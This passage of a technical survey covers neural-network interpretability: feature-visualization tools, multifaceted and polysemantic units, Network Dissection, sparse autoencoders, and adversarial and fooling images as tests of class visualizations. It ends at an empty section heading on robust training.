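Both codes distinguish the three inputs, but a user can name what a channel detects only in the local code. If the middle layers are fairly local, a network trained for a new task may need only a few of their channels for each new feature. Yosinski and colleagues therefore suggest favouring sparse connections when training new layers on top of these layers. They also note that some features match no natural part of an object.

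Finding a channel that responds to faces doesn't show that the network uses a local code, because other channels may also carry information about faces. Channel 2, with its dogs and flowers, looks more like a channel from the right-hand column.

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) offers some independent support. When GoogLeNet processed a photograph of a tabby cat, the activations in its last convolutional layer were very sparse across channels, which the paper takes as a sign that the units are highly specialized. But a channel that responds to only one image in a hundred could still respond to unrelated things, such as dogs and flowers. Establishing whether channels are specialized requires scoring every channel against many labelled images. Researchers at MIT CSAIL later did this, and they still call observations of interpretable units "just a hint" that networks may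 not be completely opaque.

The network's predictions were also unstable on webcam video. The network often labeled photographs from Flickr or Google Images correctly, with a probability near 1. A typical webcam view shows a person and no object from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so Yosinski and colleagues expected low probabilities that stayed roughly constant. The probabilities were low, but they changed considerably from moment to moment, often because of camera noise alone.

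When no class score stands out, small changes can easily reorder the top labels, so some instability is unsurprising. The first two fully connected layers, which come before the class scores, were similarly sensitive, so the instability doesn't come only from the softmax. Much of the activity in the lower layers was steadier. Yosinski and colleagues describe these differences without measuring them.

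### Other tools from 2015 and 2016

Other researchers built tools for different users. *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015) presents a display for students, based on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, a program for people who design networks. Grün and colleagues published FeatureVis, a MATLAB library, together with their taxonomy of visualization methods.

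| Tool | What the user can change | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Visualization Toolbox | The webcam scene or image file | Any channel's live response, with saved pictures of what activates it |
| Harley's display | A hand-drawn digit | Every unit's activation, weights and arithmetic |
| CNNVis | The grouping of neurons and the classes shown | Groups of neurons, their connections and training statistics |
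| FeatureVis | The image, network, method and settings | Heatmaps and synthesized or reconstructed images |

Harley's display draws every unit as a node. Lines for all the connections would fill the space between layers, so it shows only those leading into the node under the cursor. Clicking a node shows its inputs, its output and the calculation between them. If a student gradually redraws a "1" as a "2", the output for "1" falls while the output for "2" rises. The network is small enough for a student to follow an individual calculation, which would be much harder in AlexNet, but recognizing digits is also a much simpler problem than classifying photographs.

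The display responds to a pen stroke in 36 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer, well below the 100 milliseconds at which feedback stops feeling continuous. Harley measured only the display's speed, but he proposes a randomized trial to test whether students learn more with it.

CNNVis groups neurons by their average activation for each class and draws the connections between groups, with separate colours for positive and negative weights. In one case study, a researcher had changed the output and loss functions of a network for CIFAR-10 images, and training had stalled. CNNVis showed that the weights had almost stopped changing in most layers and that nearly all of them were negative. Whole groups of neurons had zero activation for every class, and the proportion of these neurons increased towards the higher layers.

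The researcher could then explain the failure. A ReLU's output is never negative, so a neuron that takes these outputs as inputs and has negative weights usually computes a negative sum. For example, inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of −1 and −0.5 give −2.5. The next ReLU then outputs zero and blocks the gradient, so the neuron's weights don't change. He added batch normalization, which rescales the values before each ReLU so they are no longer mostly negative. The network then trained successfully, with an error of 9.43%, compared with 11.33% for the original network.

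This is better evidence for a tool's usefulness than an attractive picture, because the diagnosis suggested a change and the change worked. It isn't conclusive, because batch normalization often helps training for other reasons, which could also explain why the repaired network beat the original. The researcher said he had earlier given up on the problem after reading a great deal of debugging output. He was on a team of six experts who helped design CNNVis, three of whom co-wrote the paper, so the team's praise is weaker evidence than the repaired network.

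FeatureVis is less interactive than the others, and Grün and colleagues mention real-time visualization only as a future plan. Its strength is letting a researcher apply competing methods to the same photograph. Their taxonomy divides these methods into those that change the input and measure the effect on the output, those that pass a signal backwards from an activation, and those that search for an image with the desired features. Users of the occlusion method can choose the colour of the covering box or fill it with random pixels, because Grün and colleagues also found that the colour affects the result.

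They also applied guided backpropagation to four networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, and saw more sharply focused pictures in the more accurate ones. They present this as an example of how visualization can help explain a network's performance. The comparison covers only two photographs, and sharpness is a poor guide to performance when guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for different classes.

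### Risks of informal inspection

Live testing can produce a counterexample in seconds, but only for units that somebody decides to examine. The fourth and fifth layers of AlexNet together have 640 channels. Yosinski and colleagues name a handful of detectors and don't report how many channels they inspected or how many they could not interpret. They printed a synthesized image for every convolutional channel, but no comparable record of live responses.

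The webcam adds another bias. Users can easily show it faces, shoulders, printed text and perhaps a cat, so they are likely to find detectors for these. A channel that responds to sailing boats may look inactive. Loading photographs from files helps, but only if the user thinks to include boats.

Failing to record the objects that get no response is a more serious problem. Suppose a channel responds to one household object in ten, in no pattern a person could name. A user who tries ten objects has a probability of $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$ of seeing at least one response. If a coffee mug activates the channel and she forgets the nine other objects, she may call it a mug detector. She could prevent this by writing down each prediction before the test, or by testing the channel on a new set of mugs and other objects.

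A viewer can describe a unit correctly without knowing how much it affects the network's output. Suppose the score for "Egyptian cat" were 0.1 times the activation of a face channel plus 2 times that of a cat channel. If both activations were 5, the channels would look equally active on the screen, but the face channel would add 0.5 to the score and the cat channel would add 10.

The toolbox can partly address this, because it computes the derivative of any unit with respect to any other. But a derivative doesn't always show what would happen if a channel were silent. Finding that out requires switching the channel off and rerunning the network, a feature the toolbox's manual doesn't list. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, Yosinski suggests that understanding AlexNet would require some understanding of its 60 million weights, which is a much higher standard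 than recognizing what some of its channels respond to.

### Maintenance and later tools

The original toolbox appears to be unmaintained. When Ecosyste.ms last checked it, in February 2024, the code had last changed in January 2020 and 95 issues were open. Its deconvnet and backpropagation displays depend on a modified version of Caffe, the software that Yosinski and colleagues used to train their network. An extended version, documented in GitHub's *deep visualization toolbox*, also depends on Caffe but is easier to install because it includes Caffe.

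Harley's display is easier to keep working because it runs in a web browser. Ecosyste.ms lists four online versions, which show a convolutional and a fully connected network, each in two and three dimensions, and a teaching site hosts a copy. According to the notes on that page, digits are best drawn upright and in the centre, although the training data included shifted and rotated ones.

The later tool CNNVis examines saved snapshots of a network, but all the experts who helped design it wanted to follow training as it happened. *DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2017) makes this possible, with displays that show which layers are stable and which filters are no longer useful. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (2018) notes that DeepEyes also lets users remove filters with very low activations. The same overview says that researchers had not yet fully investigated how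 to involve people effectively in the analysis.

*CNN Explainer* (2020) is meant for beginners and shares Harley's aim of making a network's calculations visible. Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed *VAC-CNN* for researchers who have to choose among many networks, since most earlier tools could compare only two. It combines measures such as accuracy with visual explanations, and researchers can use it to inspect one network or compare several.

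## Units that respond to several kinds of image

The face detector described by Yosinski and colleagues responded to people, cats and lions, and another channel in the same layer responded to dogs and flowers. Activation maximization has trouble showing this variety because each search produces only one image. Repeating the search from different random pixels may not help, since Erhan and colleagues found that most starting points led to the same pattern.

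The single image found by the search may omit some of the things a unit responds to, or blend them. Suppose a "grocery store" unit's activation is $\max(s,p)$, where $s$ measures the evidence for a shop front and $p$ the evidence for a display of produce. If the starting image gives $s=0.2$ and $p=0.3$, only $p$ affects the activation, so the search raises only $p$, and the image shows produce but no shop front. If the activation is $s+p$ instead, the search raises both, and the image mixes pieces of building with pieces of fruit.

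*Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, presents a method intended to produce a separate image for each kind of input, or facet, that a unit responds to. The method changes little about the search except the starting point.

### Starting from an average photograph

For the "grocery store" unit in CaffeNet, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs labelled "grocery store" through the network and record the 4,096 outputs of the last layer before the class scores.
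2. Reduce these to 50 numbers per photograph with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of features that vary most.
3. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, a program that places photographs with similar features close together on a flat map.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest of ten cluster centres.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
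6. Run activation maximization from each average, using a penalty on total variation and small random shifts as priors.

The resulting images for this one unit include rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The "movie theater" unit yields both rows of seats and a lit facade.

The network's top labels for two of the produce images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out that many of the training photographs labelled "grocery store" show little except apples or artichokes, so the mixed labels make sense. But the result also means that other images would raise the "grocery store" score more. The search stays close to where it starts, so some of what a viewer sees may come from the average photograph.

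To test the effect of the starting point, two photographs from different clusters were blended in varying proportions, and the search was started from each blend. It usually produced one kind of image or the other, not a hybrid. For ostriches, the result was either large heads against the sky or distant birds on a grassy plain, although the number of birds changed. Starting from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole pepper, so the starting image doesn't fully determine the result. When the search for "fishing reel" started from a fish on grass, it added more fish and no reels, which suggests that fish raise the "reel" score.

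### A prior that favours the centre

The paper's other technique, the centre-biased prior, is meant to prevent repeated fragments. Strong smoothing tends to produce a single blurry object in the middle of the image, so the search begins with strong smoothing and weakens it over three phases of 150 steps each. Meanwhile the canvas grows from 227 to 327 pixels across, and the program changes only patches centred near the middle of the canvas. Another 30 steps sharpen only the central region, and a final 10 cover the whole image to even out the sharpness.

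For "milk can", this produces one can with no surroundings. When the search starts from an average photograph that contains a blurry brown surface, the can stands on a table. The table is weak evidence of what the unit responds to, because the brown surface was already in the starting image. Adding the centre-biased prior to the multifaceted method made little difference, perhaps because an average of ImageNet photographs already has an object in the middle.

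### Hidden units

A hidden unit has no label, so Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune collected the 1,000 validation photographs, or patches of photographs, that activated it most. They clustered these by their features in the unit's layer. In a convolutional layer, they used the responses of all the channels at one position, which gives 384 numbers in the third layer.

In the hand-picked examples, units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the kind of scene.

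The first two fully connected layers were harder to interpret. The images generated for one unit looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most strongly included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so it might detect "something underwater". But the top 1,000 also included bells, human faces and trucks, and searches that started from averages of faces or cars still produced something like a turtle with goggles. For another unit, the search produced a yellow dog whether it started from a photocopier or a truck.

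The researchers used the deconvnet and layer-wise relevance propagation to find out what the photographs had in common. The deconvnet pictures were too noisy to help. The relevance propagation heatmaps marked the outlines of many different objects, so the unit might respond to a round shape vaguely like goggles. The researchers concluded that it was unclear what the unit detects.

### One concept or several

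A multifaceted unit responds to visibly different images of one concept, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert print a clear example of each from GoogLeNet: one unit responds to various kinds of ball, and another to cats, foxes and cars. They called the second kind "strange mixtures of ideas". The word "polysemantic" became usual later, after Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined it in a glossary. (The glossary uses "multifaceted" more broadly, so that it includes polysemantic units.)

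Many units are harder to classify. A shop front and a pile of artichokes look little alike, and "grocery store" counts as one concept mainly because ImageNet gives both the same label. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responds to dogs and to a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur, so it may be detecting a single feature even though it sounds polysemantic. The turtle-and-diver unit could belong in either category, depending on whether one describes it as detecting underwater scenes, round outlines, or a mixture of animals and vehicles.

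The connections between units can help explain why a unit responds to several kinds of image. Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head unit in GoogLeNet back through the network and found separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before a later unit combines them. The same network has a fairly pure car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs.

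The dog-head unit and the units that respond to both dogs and cars all combine separate inputs, so a unit's incoming connections don't show whether it represents one kind of thing or several. How later layers use the unit may be more informative. If they treat left-facing and right-facing heads alike, the combination is useful in itself. If they use other units to separate the cars from the dogs again, the network is treating them as different things that happen to share a unit.

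The evidence from 2015 and 2016 is strongest for multifaceted units. A network that correctly classifies both shop fronts and produce displays as grocery stores must have a class score that responds to both, so visualizations are hardly needed to show that class scores can be multifaceted. Yosinski and colleagues' face channel is a good example in a hidden layer. The dog-and-flower channel and the turtle-and-diver unit suggest that some units are polysemantic, but nobody had ruled out that each was responding to a visual pattern common to both kinds of image. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a later essay, cites the 2016 work as an early observation of units that seem to respond to unrelated concepts. This description is fair, although Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also considered single-concept explanations.

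### Whether clustering finds facets or creates them

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune set the number of clusters by hand, so k-means returns ten whether a unit has one facet or thirty. They call finding the true number an open problem. If ten is too many, a viewer may notice that the ten images look alike. If ten is too few, some facets share a cluster, which is harder to detect.

ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so a collection of 1,000 for the "ostrich" unit must include at least 950 without that label. The paper reports that the unit "fires highly" for leopards and lizards, but a collection that large would contain other animals even if the unit worked perfectly. The search is a useful check because it often turned averages of other animals into ostriches.

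A less obvious problem is that the clusters reflect differences between photographs that may have no effect on the unit. Suppose a unit has weights (2, 2, 0) for three features in the layer below, and three photographs have the following values:

| Photograph | Features below | Contribution to the unit | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| B | (0, 3, 5) | (0, 6, 0) | 6 |
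| C | (3, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |

Measured by their features, A and B are the closest pair, about 4.2 apart, while A and C are 5 apart. But A and C activate the unit in exactly the same way, while B activates it through a different input. Clustering the contributions would therefore group the photographs correctly. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) clusters the contributions with a program that chooses the number of clusters and can leave out ambiguous cases.

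Some recent measures of polysemanticity still divide every unit's examples into at least two clusters. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) always uses two and measures how much they differ. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try two to five. They report more polysemantic units in the last stage of ResNet-50 than in the stage before it.

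Part of their score is supposed to measure whether the clusters are more distinct than expected by chance. They estimate the chance level by rotating the data, but rotation preserves all distances, so it can't remove existing clusters. Their other checks, which compare the clusters with class labels and text descriptions, are more informative, but a unit that responds to several kinds of ball could pass them as easily as one that responds to cats and cars.

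### Random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned whether it makes sense to visualize single units, as the work described so far assumes. The co-authors included Erhan, who had introduced activation maximization, and Fergus, who had co-invented the deconvnet.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations in a layer for image $x$. The usual method looks for images that make one entry of the list large. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for

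$$x'=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal I}\,\langle\phi(x),v\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal I$ is a set of images not used in training and $v$ is a random direction, meaning a weighted mixture of all the units. If $v$ is 1 for one unit and 0 for the rest, this is the usual method.

For a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared features such as a loop at the lower left, much as the top images for single units did. The results for AlexNet looked similar. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the layer as a whole, rather than its individual units, contains most of the meaningful information. If random directions are as interpretable as single units, a coherent set of top images for a unit is weak evidence of the unit's role.

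Szegedy and colleagues' evidence consists of small sets of top images that they judged by eye. If a layer gives similar images similar activations, the images that most strongly activate a direction will probably resemble each other for many directions. They might look coherent even if the direction also responds moderately to many other kinds of image. Szegedy and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the analysis doesn't explain behaviour on the rest of the data.

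### Comparing units with rotated ones

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored how well each channel matched a set of concepts instead of judging the match by eye. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, such as "lamp" or "striped". For each channel, they compared the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% with each concept's labelled regions. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

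They then rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, replacing its 256 channels with 256 mixtures of them. For example, if a dog gives two units the activations (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1), rotating by 45 degrees can produce (0.71, −0.71) for the dog and (0.71, 0.71) for the car. The first new unit responds equally to both, but the rotation loses no information because the next layer could undo it.

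After a random rotation of the layer's activations, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. At least by this measure, the result contradicts the claim that random directions are as interpretable as units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version, found a drop in two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. It also reports that a scene classifier with retrained later layers reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% without rotation. The alignment of concepts with individual units therefore makes the layer easier to interpret, but the later layers don't need it to classify well.

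The extended version also helps explain the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. For some rotated units, the top images looked highly consistent, such as a set of heads, but the unit matched the concept less well over the whole dataset. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert likewise found that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than units.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, and the method gives each unit only its best label, so a unit that responds to both dogs and flowers could count as a dog detector. Bau and colleagues therefore show that units match concepts better than random mixtures do, but not that each unit has only one meaning. The experiment also does not rule out that carefully chosen mixtures would match concepts better than units do.

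### Polysemantic units in current vision models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 generally accept that many units, though not all, are polysemantic. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports one unit that responds only to lamps and another that responds to both doughnuts and carrots. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap works well for concepts that rarely appear together, such as dogs and cars, which share units in GoogLeNet.

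Sparse autoencoders try to recover these directions. An autoencoder turns a layer's activations $h$ into a longer list of features $z$ and then rebuilds the activations as $\hat h$. In the version that *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes, training minimizes

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The second term penalizes the total size of the features, so only a few are active for any image. This is intended to make each feature correspond to one concept. *SPARC* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that sparsity reliably produces such features.

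Bağcı and colleagues' comparison of several methods on DINOv2, a vision transformer, gives reason for more caution. One score measures how similar the images that activate a feature most are to each other. Another measures how well a description with one concept predicts the feature's activation on all images. The table also gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses the reconstructed activations. Higher is better in every column.

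| Method | Similarity of top images | Fit of one description | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.49 | 84.3 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 19.32 | 10.79 | 77.63 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.59 | 8.13 | 84.27 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.63 | 26.65 | 82.19 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.92 | 31.80 | 82.86 |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.09 | 84.29 |

Two of the autoencoders had less coherent top images than the original units, while the better ones improved both scores but lost some accuracy. DUNE, the group's own method, avoids this loss. It clusters the contributions to a unit and divides the unit's incoming weights among several subunits, whose activations add up exactly to the unit's original activation.

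These scores don't separate multifaceted units from polysemantic ones. Splitting a "grocery store" unit into shop fronts and produce would probably make each part's top images more similar, as would splitting a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Some measures also rely on a second network to compare images, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes, so the result can depend on how that network represents similarity.

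Top images can still mislead when the feature comes from an autoencoder. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, they may fail to explain features that don't correspond to one place in the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tests features more directly by giving a vision-language model a blank white image, artificially activating one feature, and having the model describe the image. Like activation maximization, this method changes the activation deliberately instead of searching for photographs that raise it.

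Autoencoders don't remove the need to choose a number of facets either. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a broad feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several narrower features in a larger autoencoder. For example, a small autoencoder might have a single feature for grocery stores, while a larger one might have separate features for shop fronts, cashiers and rows of apples.

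## Fooling images and adversarial examples as tests of the visualizations

The 2013 paper in which Szegedy and colleagues compared units with random directions also showed that a change too small to see can make a network misclassify a photograph. A year later, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* described images in which people recognize nothing but which a network classifies with near certainty. Researchers made these images with the same kinds of search that produce class images, so the results raise doubts about what class images show.

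### Changes too small to see

For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ is the network's top label and $m$ the number of pixel values. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they minimize a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, and adjust the weighting until the label switches. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

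"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding adversarial examples for every image tested. Small changes to randomly selected photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly made it classify every one as an ostrich. The average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 of the range from black to white, less than two of its 255 steps. The direction of the change matters more than its size. Random noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while much smaller adversarial changes left none.

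An adversarial example made for one network can also mislead another. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST handwritten digits into halves and trained small networks on each. They then altered test images to mislead a network trained on the first half and gave the altered images to two other networks. The table shows the error rates in percent, with the average size of the change in brackets.

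| Change to the test images | Different layer sizes, same half | Same layer sizes, other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial, as small as possible (0.062) | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Adversarial, enlarged (0.1) | 98 | 43 |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to the network trained on other images, but they transferred well when enlarged. None of these networks was convolutional, and the group had only first impressions for AlexNet.

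Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each AlexNet layer could magnify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. Multiplying the limits for all eight layers, ignoring the normalization steps, gives nearly 800,000. Because this is only an upper bound, its size doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small bound would have ruled them out.

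### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets scattered among ordinary images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes as generally accepted at the time. Networks built from ReLUs behave almost linearly over short distances, and small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear score.

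Adding a change $\eta$ to the input of a linear score $w^{\top}x$ adds $w^{\top}\eta$ to the score. If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score rises by

$$w^{\top}\eta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon m n.$$

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. That multiplies the odds of this class against a class whose score is unchanged by about 365. If the signs of the changes were random instead, the increases and decreases would nearly cancel. With every weight of size 0.01, the typical shift would be 0.01 × √150,528 / 255 ≈ 0.015.

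For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient of the training loss $J$ in place of the weights:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big).$$

This takes one backward pass, like a saliency map, but it keeps the signs of the derivatives instead of their sizes. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised a convolutional network's error to 87%, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. (Confidence here means the probability that the network assigns to its label.)

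The linear explanation also accounts for part of the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, if networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a deep network and a strongly nonlinear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the linear explanation doesn't cover every shared mistake.

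They also trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s, with an error of only 1.6%. The most damaging change to its input follows the sign of each weight, but people can't readily see what that pattern has to do with 3s and 7s. A picture of the change that most affects a classifier's score can therefore be exactly right and still be hard to understand, even when the classifier is simple and accurate.

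### Confident predictions for meaningless patterns

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made fooling images without starting from a photograph, mainly by using an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class, picks one of these images, and alters it randomly. The altered image then replaces the best image for any class in which the network gives it a higher probability.

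"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" uses two methods to evolve images. Direct evolution mutates individual pixel values, so the images look like television static. Pattern-based evolution mutates a small formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. People had already used such formulas to breed recognizable pictures, so this method could in principle have produced real-looking objects.

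| Images | Generations | Median confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, direct evolution | 200 | 99.99 |
| MNIST, pattern-based evolution | 200 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet, direct evolution | 20,000 | 21.59 |
| ImageNet, pattern-based evolution | 5,000 | 88.11 |
| ImageNet photographs, all | – | 60.3 |
| ImageNet photographs, correctly classified | – | 86.7 |

The ImageNet network was a close copy of AlexNet. Direct evolution failed for most of its classes, but for 45 classes it produced static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Pattern-based evolution produced images that scored about as high as real photographs. Gradient ascent on the pixels, the method used to make class images, also reached 99.99% confidence, and most of the resulting images were unrecognizable.

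The evolved patterns share some features with the objects they are labeled as. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images. Choosing from a list, they did well above chance for most of the images. This is much easier than naming an image, but the result suggests that people can see some of the features that raise the score.

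Many evolved images repeat one element many times. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They conclude that these networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than an object's overall structure. Extra copies can raise the score, which would be odd if the score depended on a plausible whole object. The network may still use some information about layout, since the experiment doesn't rule this out.

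Goodfellow and colleagues found that fooling a network often doesn't require a search. They gave 1,000 images of random noise to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and it gave some class a probability above 50% for 93.4% of them. Since noise also fools the network, they argue that the elaborate structure of the evolved images comes from the way the search represents images. They acknowledge that ImageNet may be different, and the poor results of direct evolution suggest that it is. The search's representation also favours symmetry, but that doesn't explain why the evolved starfish image is orange.

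Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried to make networks resist fooling images by adding an extra class for them and training a new network. On MNIST they repeated this until they had a series of 15 networks, but the median confidence for images evolved against the last one was still 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures into the extra class. People had bred these pictures with the same kind of formula as the fooling images. The network had evidently learned what such formulas produce, which may not protect it from images made in another way. Similarly, a network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to reject random noise did so perfectly, but adding a single gradient step to the noise could still fool it.

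### The argument against class images

Fooling images support an argument against the class images that Simonyan and colleagues, and others after them, synthesized:

1. Researchers read a class image as a picture of what the network has learned about the class, because it has a high score for that class.
2. Images that nobody can recognize can have equally high scores.
3. A high score therefore doesn't explain why a class image is recognizable.
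4. The recognizable images were made with an image prior, so their resemblance to the class may come from the prior and not from the network.

The claim about scores has good support. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune added the squared penalty to gradient ascent, the images became more recognizable, but the average confidence fell to 98.6%. With more blurring, some images became clearer still, but many never reached 99% confidence. The clearest images therefore did not have the highest confidence. These figures are probabilities, but the claim probably holds for scores too, because a search without a penalty can raise the class score at least as far as a search with one.

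The conclusion about the prior is less certain because it depends on which prior the researcher used. The argument is weak against images made with blurring, because blurring can't add a beetle's shape, but it is much stronger against images from a generator trained on photographs.

A more general defence of class images is that photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images, and training constrains the network only on that part. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's leading explanation for fooling images is that a classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given an image. It divides the entire space of images, so the region it assigns to "starfish" extends far beyond images that look like starfish. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise conclude that these models "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold" around the training data.

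On this view, it is legitimate to use a prior to find the highest-scoring image among those that look natural. A fooling image shows what can score highly among all possible images, which most users of a classifier have no reason to ask about. This is a good defence of using a prior, but in practice the search doesn't stay among natural-looking images. *Don't trust your eyes* trained a classifier to distinguish photographs from images synthesized with the 2017 method, and it was right 99.49% of the time.

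Adversarial examples are harder to dismiss than fooling images because they look just like photographs, so a prior that favours natural appearance would not exclude them. If the invisible changes affect the score because they match something real the network has learned, a class image that shows only visible features leaves out part of that learning.

### Predictive features that people do not notice

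In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the invisible changes carry useful information. They picked a random new label for each training image and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. Then they trained a new network on the altered images with the new labels. The training set looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". The new network had to learn from the invisible changes, because the visible content no longer predicted the label.

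They tested the new networks on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The table gives accuracy in percent for CIFAR-10 and for a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row makes it unlikely that the network learned from a little visible information about the new class added by the alterations. In that row, for example, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship", so a network that learned from visible content would get the test photographs wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%, far above chance for ten classes.

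Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. They help to classify ordinary photographs, but a tiny change can reverse them. The group concludes that visualization priors hide predictive features, and that no explanation of an ordinary network can be both faithful and meaningful to people while the network relies on non-robust features. The experiment supports the first conclusion well, but the second is too strong as a general rule, because an explanation of one decision could be fairly complete if that decision depends mostly on visible features.

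Another of their experiments shows the problem in feature inversion. They started from an unrelated image and changed it until a network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same features as for a chosen photograph. With an ordinary network, the result tended to look more like the starting image than the photograph. But new networks trained on such images with the photographs' labels classified real test images well, so the images contained information about the class that a viewer would have missed.

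Later work disputes how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a useful feature should also help a network learn generally good representations. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) summarizes findings that non-robust features work in supervised training but do poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and when reused for other tasks. This matters more for deciding whether the features are real properties of objects than for visualization, because the networks of 2013 to 2016 were mostly supervised classifiers, and a visualization is supposed to show the features they use, whether or not those features are useful elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't exploit predictive features.

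### Clearer gradients from robust training

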